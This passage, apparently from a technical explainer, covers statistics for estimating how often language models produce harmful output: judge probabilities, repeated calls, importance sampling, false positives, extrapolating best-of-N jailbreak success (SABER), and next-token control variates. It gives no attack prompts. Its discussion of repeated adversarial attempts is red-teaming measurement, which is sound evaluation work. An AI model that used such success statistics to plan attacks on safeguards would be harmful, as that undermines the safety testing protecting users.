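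Some evaluators round g, counting a response as harmful when g exceeds one half. This restores the binary verdict that g was meant to replace. In the example, rounding turns the harmful and borderline responses into ones and everything else into zeros, so the rate becomes 10%, with a standard error of 0.30 points. If the borderline group had g = 0.49 instead of 0.59, the rounded rate would be 5%, while the average of g would be 8.75%. A majority vote is a softer kind of rounding. In the example, the majority of three verdicts gives 8.1%, while the plain average of the same verdicts has expectation 9.25%.

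A judge at temperature zero rounds its probability of "harmful", g, to 0 or 1 for every response, so g(1 − g) is zero and there is no judge randomness left to remove. This does not make the estimated rate more precise, just as lowering the tested model's temperature does not. All the variance is now between responses, and in the example it is larger than the variance of the original noisy verdicts.

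Lowering the temperature from 1 to zero can also make the choice of instructions matter more. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.6-27B to choose between pairs of answers under 48 wordings of the same instructions. Two calls with the same wording disagreed 35% of the time at temperature 1 and 0.6% of the time at temperature zero, but their measure of how much verdicts depend on the wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054.

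They explain this with a simple model. If half the wordings lean slightly toward one answer and half toward the other, lowering the temperature turns each lean into a fixed choice. The total disagreement stays the same, but it shifts from between repeated calls to between wordings, so someone who uses a single wording never sees it. Standard measures didn't show the increase in sensitivity to wording because they include call-to-call noise in that sensitivity, and the noise was falling at the same time.

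### Judges that reason first

Many judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. The probability at the verdict token then depends on the reasoning that came before it. Call this probability h. It is the chance of "harmful" given the response and one particular chain of reasoning, while g is the average of h over all the chains the judge might have written. The judge randomness for one response splits again:

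g(1 − g) = E[h(1 − h) | R] + Var(h | R)

Using the judge's probability h in place of its verdict removes the h(1 − h) term from the variance. The variance between chains remains, and only repeated calls reduce it. Averaging h over M calls divides this variance by M.

A single reading of h removes little of the judge's randomness when the reasoning has already settled the verdict. Suppose that for a borderline response, h is 0.98 after 59% of reasoning chains and 0.02 after the rest. The average is still 0.59, but h(1 − h) is only 0.02, compared with a total variance of 0.24, so using h from one chain in place of the verdict removes 8% of the judge randomness for that response. Averaging eight plain verdicts would remove 87.5%, and averaging eight values of h would remove 88.5%.

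Measurements are consistent with this. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had judges score answers from 1 to 9, with and without first writing a brief explanation. On the benchmark RewardBench, explaining first cut the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution from 0.103 to 0.039, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The distribution narrowed in every setting where they measured it. They used one fixed explanation per answer, generated by always taking the most likely token, so their figures describe the spread of h(1 − h) but not the variation between chains.

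Feng and colleagues measured disagreement between complete calls and found the opposite effect. Allowing Gemma4-31B-IT up to 1,024 tokens of thinking raised the chance that two calls disagree from 1.3% to 9.3% on 32 test items, and by 5.3 percentage points on 80 new ones. Both findings can hold because a judge can be nearly certain at the end of each chain of thought and still reach different conclusions in different chains. An evaluator who looked only at the verdict token would see probabilities close to 0 and 1 and wrongly conclude that the judge's verdicts barely vary between calls.

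Using a single fixed chain, such as the most likely one, can also bias the average over responses. The value of h from one randomly sampled chain is an unbiased estimate of g, so averaging these values over responses gives an unbiased estimate of p.

Firm verdicts are common even without written reasoning. Gulati and Wunder studied six combinations of model and maths test, and in each, between 68% and 96% of the scores were at most 0.02 or at least 0.98. The running example, with 90% of responses at 0.02, is within this range. A test with fewer doubtful cases would gain less from using the probability.

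### Repeated calls

When a service hides token probabilities, or the judge reasons before giving its verdict, the way to estimate g is to call the judge repeatedly, which is more expensive. In the example, K verdicts per response give a variance of (0.0497 + 0.0342/K)/n. A second verdict on an old response reduces variance more than spending the same money on new responses only if generating a new response costs more than about three judge calls. That could be true for an agent that works for an hour before anyone can judge it, but seldom for a chat reply.

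Some services charge for the judge's input only once when they return several outputs, which lowers the price. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, requested eight scores at a time this way and paid about five times the price of a single score.

A judge's scores vary more across repeated calls on some responses than on others, so giving every response the same number of calls seems wasteful. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, begin with a few calls on every response to estimate the variance of its scores. Each further call goes to the response with the largest estimated variance divided by the number of calls it has already received. The number of calls per response ends up roughly proportional to the variance.

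They tested this on 1,000 prompt-response pairs from HelpSteer2, a set of general chat answers with human ratings. For each pair, they collected 30 ratings from a judge and simulated further calls by drawing from those 30. They measured the largest error in any of the 1,000 average scores. For GPT-4.1 nano's ratings of helpfulness, the adaptive rule gave an error of 0.265 with 50,000 calls. Equal allocation gave 0.413 with 50,000 calls and 0.291 with 100,000.

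The paper's summary that the adaptive rule saves about half the calls is a little generous. Across two judges and four attributes, the rule at 50,000 calls matched or beat equal allocation at 100,000 in four of eight cases, and in the other four its error was 6% to 22% higher. One of the method's parameters was also tuned on these same experiments, and with a bad choice of that parameter the advantage at 50,000 calls almost disappeared.

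More fundamentally, a harmful-output rate is an average, so its precision depends on the errors across all responses, not just the largest one. If response i gets nᵢ judge calls whose verdicts have variance σᵢ², judge randomness adds the sum of σᵢ²/nᵢ, divided by the squared number of responses, to the variance of the estimated rate. For the same total number of calls, making nᵢ proportional to σᵢ² gives exactly the same variance as using equal calls, so this allocation can greatly improve the worst score without improving the average.

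The best allocation of calls for estimating the average is proportional to the standard deviation σᵢ. In the running example, it would cut the judge's part of the variance by 20% compared with equal allocation. That part is already small with an average of eight calls per response, so the total variance would fall by less than 2%.

Adaptive calling can also introduce bias. If an evaluator asks for two verdicts, adds a third only when they disagree, and averages them all, the average for a response with g = 0.1 has expectation 0.076. It is too low because a single "harmful" verdict always triggers a third call, which will probably return "harmless", while two "harmless" verdicts trigger no further call. In the running example, the expected reported rate would be 8.9% instead of 9.25%, a bias larger than the standard error obtained using g. An evaluator can avoid this by using pilot calls to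 set the number of calls per response and leaving the pilot verdicts out of the average.

### Accuracy and precision

Most published evidence for using judgment distributions concerns accuracy, meaning how often the judge agrees with humans about which answer is better. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the mean of the judge's score distribution with its most likely score, for four judges on two benchmarks. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When Llama-3.1-8B scored RewardBench answers one at a time without an explanation, using the mean raised accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3%.

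Much of this gain comes from breaking ties. On a nine-point scale, two answers often have the same most likely score, as happened in 35% of Llama's pairs. The benchmark gives half credit for a tie, but the mean picked the right answer in 69% of the tied pairs, an improvement of 19 points. Across all pairs, that adds 6.7 points, nearly the whole gain of 7.1. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 3.7 of the 4.0 points gained.

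Lail and Markham report a larger improvement from averaging eight calls. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four answers, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 81.5%, with most of the gain by the third call. Ties, which this benchmark counts as errors, fell from 20.4% to 4.5%. That drop is larger than the rise in accuracy, so breaking ties could again account for the whole gain. Ties also affect Gulati and Wunder's comparison. Gemma 3's probability of YES separated right from wrong maths answers with an AUROC of 0.848, compared with 0.703 for its plain verdict, because all answers with the same verdict are tied.

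A harmful-output rate is a sum, so it has no ties to break, and averaging eight verdicts per response doesn't change its expected value. Using g improves only the precision of the estimate, by 41% in the running example or by whatever share a pilot finds. The better ranking becomes useful when the evaluator combines g with human labels, because a score that follows the labels more closely leaves a smaller error to correct. Repeated calls also can't replace a panel of different judges, since they average over one model's randomness but keep its biases.

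Changing the judge's instructions does alter the expected rate. Lail and Markham added a sentence to the prompt that named what mattered in each category, and with one call per answer, accuracy rose by 3.0 points overall and 3.3 points on safety questions. However, a more accurate judge can report a rate further from θ. In the earlier variant of the example with a false positive rate of 0.5%, the errors nearly cancel. Raising the sensitivity from 90% to 100% in that variant reduces the judge's mistakes but increases the bias in the rate from 0.03 to 0.48 points.

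## Sampling where harmful outputs are more common

The methods so far sample responses from the tested model as it normally runs, and nearly all of those from a very safe model are refusals. If one response in 10,000 to some prompt is harmful, a sample of 10,000 contains one harmful response on average, and none 37% of the time. The standard error, as a fraction of the rate, is roughly one over the square root of the expected number of harmful responses. Reducing it to 10% takes about 100 expected harmful responses, which means sampling a million responses to that one prompt.

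Importance sampling avoids most of that work. The evaluator draws responses from a different distribution, in which harmful outputs are common, and weights each response to correct for the difference between the two distributions.

### The estimator and its variance

Take a single prompt. Let P(x) be the probability that the tested model gives response x, and Q(x) the probability of x under the distribution the evaluator samples from, which statisticians call the proposal. Each response drawn from Q gets the weight

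w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

and the estimate from k draws is

(1/k) × sum of w(xᵢ) × V(xᵢ)

where V is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0. A response that is 5,000 times as likely under the proposal as under the tested model counts as 1/5,000 of a response. The average comes out right because Q cancels. Summing Q(x) × w(x) × V(x) over all possible responses gives the sum of P(x) × V(x), which is the judged rate p for this prompt.

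The cancellation works only if Q(x) is above zero for every response that the tested model could give and the judge would flag. This is the coverage condition. If the proposal can never produce one of these responses, the estimate omits that response's share of p, however many draws the evaluator takes.

The variance follows from the same cancellation:

variance = (p × w̄ − p²) / k

Here w̄ is the average weight of the flagged responses that the tested model itself would produce. In plain sampling every weight is 1, so importance sampling has lower variance exactly when w̄ is below 1. The ideal proposal would produce only flagged responses, in the same proportions as the tested model. Every weight would then equal p and the variance would be zero, but in general nobody can sample from that distribution.

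As a toy case, suppose that harmful responses have a total probability of 0.0001 under the tested model and 0.5 under the proposal, that they all have the same weight, and that the judge makes no errors. Each harmful response then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 500 of 1,000 draws from the proposal are harmful, and the estimate has a standard error of about 3% of the rate. Plain sampling would need ten million responses to reach the same standard error.

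### Signs of unstable weights

Real savings are far smaller because the weights vary. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the weight is a product of one ratio per token, and small mismatches compound. If the squared ratio averages 1.02 at each token, independently of the others, the squared weight of a 300-token response averages about 380. In that case, 1,000 draws would estimate an ordinary average less precisely than three draws from the tested model.

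A common diagnostic is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

The effective sample size equals the number of draws when the weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one weight dwarfs the others. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues show it next to each estimate on their dashboards (*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, 2026). The evaluator can also check that the weights of all the draws, flagged or not, average about 1, which they should if the proposal covers every response the tested model can produce. An estimate that jumps whenever one new response is added is another bad sign.

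None of these checks can reveal a kind of response that the proposal could produce but hasn't yet. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe an extreme version of this problem in small models, where they sample inputs and the rare event is one particular output token. Importance sampling can be unbiased in principle, but for the rarest events it often finds no input that triggers the token and returns zero. If an unbiased estimator returns zero in 99 runs out of 100, the estimate from the remaining run must be 100 times the true probability on average.

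One standard protection is to draw a share a of the responses from the tested model itself. Q(x) is then at least a × P(x), so no weight can exceed 1/a, and coverage holds.

### How many samples it saves

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to harmful responses in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using a less safe version of each tested model as the proposal distribution. They tested five open models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks, and graded the responses with that benchmark's own judge. For reference, they also drew 10,000 responses per request from each tested model.

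The reference samples show why a model's less likely outputs matter. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most likely token, the judge flagged its response to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% of the requests had at least one flagged response. For Olmo-3-7B, the corresponding shares were 0.3% and 17.9%.

Angell and colleagues used a tenth of the requests to choose one proposal per model, picking the candidate expected to give the least noisy estimates. With 1,000 draws per request, the importance-sampling estimates mostly agreed with the reference. They report that importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 draws are enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. They found similar gains for sycophancy and hallucination in two of the models, and the gains were larger where the behaviour was rarer.

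The evidence is weakest for the rarest outputs. At a true probability of 1 in 10,000, a reference sample of 10,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing no harmful ones, and the comparison leaves out requests whose samples contained none. A reference estimate of 10 in 10,000 has a 95% interval from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. The paper lists individual estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, which no sample of this size could confirm. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments cover only single-turn conversations with models that don't reason before answering.

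A competing group, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), got worse results with the method. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, they ran it on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples and found errors of 31%, 44% and 129% on three categories of harm. This is hard to treat as a fair test, because a proposal is meant to produce harmful responses more often than the tested model does, and in the first two categories theirs produced them less often (2.3% and 1.9% of draws, compared with 2.6% and 3.8%).

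Their own method samples only from the tested model. At intervals it copies the partial responses that seem headed toward harm, drops some of the others, and divides the weights to keep the estimate unbiased. Its errors were 14%, 16% and 26%. However, by the yes-or-no formula, plain sampling with the same budget, averaged over the same five runs, would have had standard errors of about 9%, 7% and 28% of the rate. Harm at 2% to 4% is not rare enough to need these methods. On a much rarer event, a toxic story with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best version of their method was about twice as efficient as plain sampling.

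Importance sampling also reduces only the variance within prompts, W in the earlier notation, and the variance between prompts can be very large. When Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 non-adversarial rewordings of each of 309 of the requests, the estimated probability of harm often changed by orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it went from about 1 in a million to 19%. If one prompt out of 1,000 has a 19% rate and the rest have a rate of 1 in 10,000, it contributes nearly twice as much to the average as the other 999 together, and plain sampling can easily measure its rate. Importance sampling is therefore most useful for estimating the risk of one particular request, or when harm is rare on every prompt.

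### Choosing which responses to grade

The same weighting works when the responses already exist but only some can be graded. Dobi and colleagues measure what fraction of views on Pinterest go to content that breaks a given policy. Safety models already in use give every item a risk score. Each day the system samples items with probabilities that increase with the score and the number of views, has a language model label them, and weights each label by one over the item's selection probability. The score is used only to select items, not to label them. Adding a small constant to the score keeps every item's selection probability above zero, which satisfies the coverage condition.

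Over a year of daily runs, score-based selection raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas, compared with selection by views alone. The number of labels needed may not fall by as much, as the running example shows. Suppose a cheap filter gives a high score to exactly the harmful and borderline responses, which make up 10% of a very large pool, and the evaluator can pay for 10,000 verdicts.

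| Share of verdicts spent on high scores | Share of graded responses flagged | Standard error of the weighted rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (plain sampling) | 9% | 0.29 points |
| 40% | 31% | 0.19 points |
| 70% | 53% | 0.24 points |
| 90% | 67% | 0.40 points |

The best split is close to 40%, and it more than halves the variance. At 90%, the sample contains seven times as many flagged responses as plain sampling, but the estimate is noisier than plain sampling's because the judge still flags 2% of the plainly harmless responses, and each of those flags now counts nine times. An evaluator should choose the split that minimizes the standard error rather than the one that finds the most harmful responses.

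The weighted rate has an expected value of 9.25% in every row. A poor filter widens the interval but doesn't shift the estimate, so when Dobi and colleagues replace the scoring model, they run the old and new versions side by side and check that the estimates agree within their error. The paper gives a separate correction for labelling errors, but in production the team prefers to leave the rate uncorrected and monitor the labelling model's accuracy.

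### False positives at very low rates

Everything above concerns p. At low rates p can be a very poor guide to θ. Take a true rate of 1 in 10,000 and a judge much better than the one in the running example, with 90% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 0.1%:

p = 0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.001 = 0.00109

The judged rate is about eleven times the true rate, and only one in twelve flagged responses is harmful. If developers halved the true rate, the judged rate would fall by 4%.

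Many judges have false positive rates above 0.1%. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 judge configurations on conversations with AI companions and reports false positive rates from 3% to 90%. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, even a 3% false positive rate would make p about 300 times the true rate. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) studied 21 model-based evaluators for an educational product and found that even with a 1% false positive rate, false positives far outnumber real failures once those become rare.

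Plain refusals are probably much easier to judge than companion conversations. In the tail-risk experiment, 82% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B had no flagged responses out of 10,000 per request. Even if every flag on the other requests was false, and false flags were equally likely on all requests, the false positive rate would be only about 2 in 100,000. That would hardly distort a true rate of 1 in 10,000, but it would far exceed a true rate of 1 in a million. An evaluator can't establish a false positive rate this low with an ordinary human-labelled set. If 500 harmless responses produce no false positives, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

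False positives can also make importance sampling much less precise. In the toy case, half of the proposal's responses are harmful, so harmless ones are about half as common as under the tested model. Suppose the judge flags all the harmful responses and 0.1% of the harmless ones. The last column multiplies each group's probability under the tested model by its weight, which gives the group's contribution to p × w̄ in the variance formula.

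| Flagged responses | Probability under the tested model | Probability under the proposal | Weight | Contribution to the variance formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.00000002 |
| Harmless | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 2 | 0.002 |

The false positives contribute 100,000 times as much as the harmful responses. With a perfect judge, the proposal was 10,000 times as efficient as plain sampling, but its variance per draw is now 0.0020, higher than the 0.0011 for plain sampling. Capping the weights doesn't help, since none of them exceeds 2.

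In practice this failure would be hard to notice. With 1,000 draws, 61% of runs contain no false positive. Those runs give an estimate near 0.0001, an effective sample size of about 500 among the flagged responses, and a tiny standard error. The estimate happens to be close to θ but is far below p, the rate the estimator is unbiased for. Another 30% of runs contain one false positive, which raises the estimate to about 0.0021 and cuts the effective sample size to 1.1. Human review of the flagged responses would remove the false positives but not the misses.

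If the proposal also makes false positives more common, the estimate is precise but wrong. For example, if the less safe model often writes harmless text on dangerous subjects, the judge's false positives might have probability 0.25 under the proposal instead of 0.0005. The variance would then fall to about 1/390 of that under plain sampling, but the estimate would converge to 0.0011, eleven times the true rate.

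A proposal aimed at one kind of harm can miss other responses that the judge flags. Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the score at which a story counted as toxic and reusing the old samples. The tail-risk method's error rose from 3% to 58%, and its estimates after the change were always too low, while most versions of their own method stayed within 6%. Missing false positives happens to bring the estimate closer to θ, but the same proposal would also miss an unexpected kind of real harm.

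### Extrapolating from more frequent events

Extrapolation estimates the rate of a rare event without sampling the event itself. The evaluator measures something more frequent, fits a curve to the measurements, and extends the curve to the range where direct measurement would take too many samples.

SABER, a method from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predicts S(N), the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attack attempts succeeds. It assumes that the success probability per attempt varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family of curves between 0 and 1. The evaluator makes n attempts per request and fits the two parameters to the numbers of successes. For large N, the share of requests on which no attempt has succeeded yet shrinks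 as a power of N:

1 − S(N) ≈ (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

The smaller the parameter α is, the more requests have success probabilities close to zero and the more slowly S(N) rises.

The experiments used 159 requests from the benchmark HarmBench, three attacks, two tested models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted S(1,000) with an average error of 1.66 percentage points and a largest error of 6 points. The simple alternative treats each request's observed success frequency as its true probability, so a request with no success in 100 attempts gets a probability of zero. This method was off by 12.04 points.

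These results support extrapolating by a factor of ten in settings where attacks mostly succeed eventually. The measured S(1,000) was above 87% in ten of the twelve combinations. Over larger ranges, the estimate depends on the assumed curve. If S(100) is 50% and α is 0.3, the formula gives 75% at 1,000 attempts and 94% at 100,000. But if 40% of the requests can never succeed, the true share can't exceed 60%. A hundred attempts can barely distinguish a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, because the second kind also has no successes in a hundred attempts 99% of the time. Feng, Liu and colleagues extend the formula to include a share of requests that can never succeed, but the evaluator still has to estimate that share from the same data.

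Importance sampling doesn't depend on a fitted curve. A bad proposal distribution makes its estimate noisy, but more draws reduce that noise as long as the coverage condition holds, whereas more data won't correct an extrapolation from the wrong curve.

False positives accumulate over repeated attempts. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per attempt, a model that never produced anything harmful would have a measured S(1,000) of 63%. The published results already depend on the choice of judge. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the measured S(1,000) was 98% with one judge and 88% with the other, a larger gap than any of SABER's prediction errors.

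Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, extrapolate across models instead of across attempts. They blend the tested model with a less safe variant in varying proportions and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. Where the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly linearly as the tested model's share grows, so they extend the line to estimate the rate for the tested model alone.

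They tested this on Qwen 3 4B, using HarmBench requests that it never complied with in 100 attempts. The task was to predict which of these requests would get at least one compliant answer in 100,000 attempts. Extrapolation separated the two groups as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many responses. It also did better than importance sampling, but that comparison used the less safe variant as the proposal without the tuning that Angell and colleagues relied on. The score was AUROC, which depends only on the order of the predictions, so predicted rates that were all ten times too high would have scored the same. The authors warn that the straight line may not hold in other settings.

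## Using the tested model's next-token probabilities

At each step of a response, the tested model computes a probability for every possible next token, but ordinary sampling keeps only the token it picks. An evaluator who also stores the probabilities, which show how else the response might have gone, can estimate the harmful-output rate more precisely without sampling more responses.

Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, do this with functions called potentials. A potential assigns a number to every prefix of a response, from no tokens to the full text. For a harmful-output rate, that number is a guess at the final harm score. The guess could come from a small classifier or a hand-written rule. A bad guess can make the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

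### Correcting for the first token

Suppose the first token shows whether a response complies or refuses. For one prompt, 10% of responses begin by complying, and 48.2% of those are harmful. The other 90% begin by refusing, and 0.2% of those are harmful. The overall rate is 5%, as in the running example, and with accurate labels a single score has a variance of 0.0475.

By chance, 120 of 1,000 sampled responses might begin by complying instead of the expected 100, which would push the estimated rate up by about one point. The evaluator can correct for this, because the model's first-token probabilities give the true share exactly. Let Y be the harm score of a response and φ₁ the guess after its first token. The corrected score is

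Y − φ₁ + (average of φ₁ over all possible first tokens)

The average comes from the model's probabilities rather than the sample. The difference between φ₁ and its average has mean zero, so the corrected score has the same mean as Y. Statisticians call φ₁ a control variate, a quantity with a known mean that cancels part of an estimator's noise.

If the guesses are the exact group rates, the correction removes the variance of those rates:

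0.1 × (0.482 − 0.05)² + 0.9 × (0.002 − 0.05)² = 0.0207

That leaves 0.0268, or 44% less than before. Rao-Blackwellization does the opposite and removes the variance within the groups.

The correction can help even when the guesses are wrong. In this example, only the gap between the two guesses affects the variance, which equals 0.0268 + 0.09 × (0.48 − gap)².

| Guess after complying | Guess after refusing | Mean of the corrected score | Variance |
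|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No correction | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 48.2% | 0.2% | 5% | 0.0268 |
| 30% | 1% | 5% | 0.0300 |
| 98% | 0% | 5% | 0.0493 |
| 0% | 48% | 5% | 0.1097 |

Any gap between 0 and 96 points reduces the variance. Guesses that point the wrong way, as in the last row, more than double it.

### From one token to a whole response

Write φₜ for the guess after t tokens, starting with φ₀ before the response begins. When the response ends, after T tokens, the actual score Y replaces the guess. The score is then the first guess plus all the later changes:

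Y = φ₀ + (φ₁ − φ₀) + (φ₂ − φ₁) + … + (Y − φ_T)

The intermediate guesses cancel, so this holds for any potential. The last change happens when the model stops by sampling an end token, which has its own probability.

Each change depends on which token the model happened to draw. Re and colleagues replace it with its expectation over all the tokens the model could have drawn at that point:

estimate = φ₀ + sum over all steps of (expected next guess − current guess)

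Suppose the current guess is 10%, and the next token will raise it to 40% with probability 0.2 or lower it to 1% with probability 0.8. The expected next guess is 8.8%, so this step contributes −1.2 percentage points whichever token comes next.

The replacement preserves the mean because, at any given prefix, the actual change averages to the expected change. This remains true after averaging over prefixes, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means even when the steps depend on one another. If Y is the judge's verdict, the estimator is therefore unbiased for the judged rate p, not for θ.

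The best possible guess is the exact probability of harm given the prefix. That probability equals the average of its possible next values, since every harmful response must continue with one of the possible next tokens. The expected changes are then all zero, so the estimator always returns φ₀, the true value for that prompt, and has zero variance. Nobody can use this potential in practice, because φ₀ is the number the evaluator is trying to find, but it shows that a good potential gives guesses that don't drift in a predictable direction.

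The estimator also equals Y minus the sum of the surprises, where each surprise is the new guess minus its expected value. The one-token correction above subtracts only the first surprise.

Zero variance here refers to repeated responses to one prompt. Potentials reduce W, the variance within prompts, but do not change B, the variance between prompts. The judge's randomness also remains, unless the evaluator uses the judge's probability of "harmful" as the final score.

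### Why the variance can go up

Replacing each actual change with its expected change never increases the variance of that term, but it can increase the variance of the sum. Geyer's objection applies here because each step conditions on a different prefix.

Amini and colleagues overlooked this in their estimator of the KL divergence, which measures how much two language models differ. The divergence is the average log ratio of a response's probability under the first model to its probability under the second, taken over responses from the first model. This log ratio is a sum with one term per token. Amini and colleagues replace each term with its exact expectation over the next token and claim that the resulting estimator never has a higher variance than plain sampling.

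Re and colleagues show that this is a potential estimator, with the log ratio of the prefix as the potential, and disprove the claim with a small example. The first model writes "ax" or "bx" with probability 1/2 each. The second writes "ax" or "bx" with probability 1/4 each, and "bz" with probability 1/2. Both of the first model's responses are twice as likely under it as under the second model, so the log ratio is always log 2, or about 0.69, and plain sampling has no variance.

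| Response | First token, actual | Second token, actual | Sum | First token, expected | Second token, expected | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ax | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |
| bx | −0.41 | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 1.10 | 1.24 |

In the actual log ratios, a low first term always comes with a high second term, so the two offset each other. Averaging the first term removes this offset but leaves the second term as variable as before. The estimates still average 0.69, but their standard deviation is now 0.55.

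Such cases are uncommon in practice. Re and colleagues estimated KL divergences for eight combinations of models and response lengths, with 512 prompts each. The potential estimator had higher variance than plain sampling on 63 of the 4,096 prompts. All 63 came from one pair of models, the versions of Tülu-3 before and after preference training, where they made up 12.3% of the prompts.

The general condition takes one line to derive. Write A for the plain estimate and D for the plain estimate minus the potential estimate, so that D is the average over responses of the summed surprises. Then

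Var(A − D) = Var(A) + Var(D) − 2 Cov(A, D)

and the potential estimator does at least as well as plain sampling exactly when

Cov(A, D) ≥ ½ Var(D)

The surprises reduce variance only if they correlate with the score strongly enough to offset the noise they add. In the counterexample, A is constant, so its covariance with D is zero while Var(D) is positive.

### Scaling the correction

The evaluator can subtract a multiple of D instead of all of it. Since D has mean zero, the estimate A − αD is unbiased for any fixed coefficient α. The variance is lowest at

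α = Cov(A, D) / Var(D)

where it is smaller than Var(A) by Cov(A, D)²/Var(D). This reduction can't be negative, so with the best coefficient even a terrible potential does no harm. In the counterexample the best coefficient is zero, which restores plain sampling.

For the last three rows of the first-token table, the best coefficients are 1.66, 0.49 and −1, and each reduces the variance to 0.0268. Scaling can correct any wrong gap between two groups, but over thousands of different prefixes it multiplies every guess by the same coefficient, so it can't fix a potential that ranks prefixes badly.

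In practice, evaluators have to estimate the coefficient, which weakens the guarantee. When Re and colleagues repeated the KL experiment of Amini and colleagues, single-response estimates had a standard deviation of 3.32 with plain sampling, 2.05 with the potential and 1.90 with a fitted coefficient. On the 63 problem prompts, fitting lowered the median variance ratio to plain sampling from 1.13 to 0.97, but about a third of these prompts stayed above 1. For estimates of entropy, which measures how unpredictable a model's output is, there were ten problem prompts. All ten stayed above 1 after fitting, and their median ratio rose from 1.05 to 1.09.

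### Fitting on one part, estimating on another

The proof of unbiasedness assumes that the potential and the coefficient are fixed in advance. If the evaluator fits them to the same responses used in the estimate, the proof no longer applies, and a flexible potential can badly distort the estimate.

Suppose the tested model has a million equally likely openings, and the evaluator samples 1,000 responses, 50 of them harmful. A potential could memorize this sample by assigning 1 to the 50 openings that led to harm and 0 to every other opening. The difference between score and assigned value would then be zero for every response, and the estimate would reduce to the average value over all openings, which is 50 in a million. The evaluator would report a rate of 0.005% with no visible noise, when the true rate is about 5%.

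Cross-fitting prevents this. The evaluator splits the responses into, say, five parts. For each part, the evaluator fits the potential and the coefficient on the other four, then computes the estimate on that part. The fit did not use that part's responses, so the potential is fixed for them and the proof holds. The average of the five estimates is unbiased and uses every response.

Choosing the potential with the lowest variance on the final sample is also a form of fitting, so it needs the same care. Re and colleagues use nested cross-fitting. Within the four training parts, they fit each candidate on three and measure its variance on the fourth, repeating this until each part has been the fourth. They then refit the candidate with the lowest variance on all four parts and apply it to the left-out part. In a safety evaluation with several responses per prompt, it would make sense to keep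 all the responses to one prompt in the same part, since they aren't independent.

### Hard-to-read children's stories

Re and colleagues tested learned potentials on a rare-event problem from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026). That paper studied how often TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on simple children's stories, writes text that is very hard to read. The model continued a fixed opening about a rhinoceros for 100 tokens. A standard formula converted the counts of characters, words and sentences into a readability score that roughly matches a school grade.

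Dorman and colleagues sampled from tilted distributions, which multiply the probability of each story by an exponential function of its score. They couldn't sample from these directly, so they built chains of stories. At each step they cut the current story at some point, had the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the new story by a rule that favours the scores they were looking for. They then combined samples from many strengths of tilt, using importance weights estimated from the same samples.

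Each method generated about 400 million tokens. Plain sampling found few or no stories with extreme scores, while tilted sampling covered the whole range and reached densities orders of magnitude lower. The estimates for extreme scores are imprecise, since doubling the length of the chains changed some of them by almost their full size, but Dorman and colleagues think they are likely to be of the right order of magnitude.

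Many of the highest-scoring stories were degenerate text that repeated one syllable dozens of times, which the formula counts as a very long word. An evaluator who searches for extreme values of an automated harm score could likewise find mostly scoring errors. Tilting by a yes-or-no verdict would also work poorly when nearly every response gets a 0, because the chain would have no gradual score to guide it toward harmful responses. Dorman and colleagues recommend smoothly varying proxies for such cases.

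Re and colleagues repeated the experiment with 6.68 million samples and kept the original weights. They divided the readability scale into 80 bins and estimated the probability that a story falls in each. Their simplest potential is zero until the story ends, so it averages only over the final token. Two learned potentials predict the final bin from the counts of characters, words and sentences so far, one by logistic regression and the other by extrapolating the counts to the full length.

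| Potential | Median variance relative to the original estimator |
|---|---|
| Final token only | 0.92 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 |
| Extrapolated counts | 0.87 |
| Chosen by nested cross-fitting | 0.88 |

The median is over the 64 bins that contained samples, and the 95% interval for the last row is 0.86 to 0.91. The original estimator would need about 900,000 more samples to achieve the same 12% reduction. Because the weights are estimates, the result is unbiased only in the limit of large samples.

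This is a modest gain, and two-thirds of it comes from averaging over the last token. Applying the learned potentials also took ten jobs of 32 processor cores each, running for 50 to 95 minutes. For a model with only 8 million parameters, generating 900,000 more short stories would probably take less compute. The method would be more worthwhile for a large model, because generation takes far more compute while simple potentials like these take about the same.

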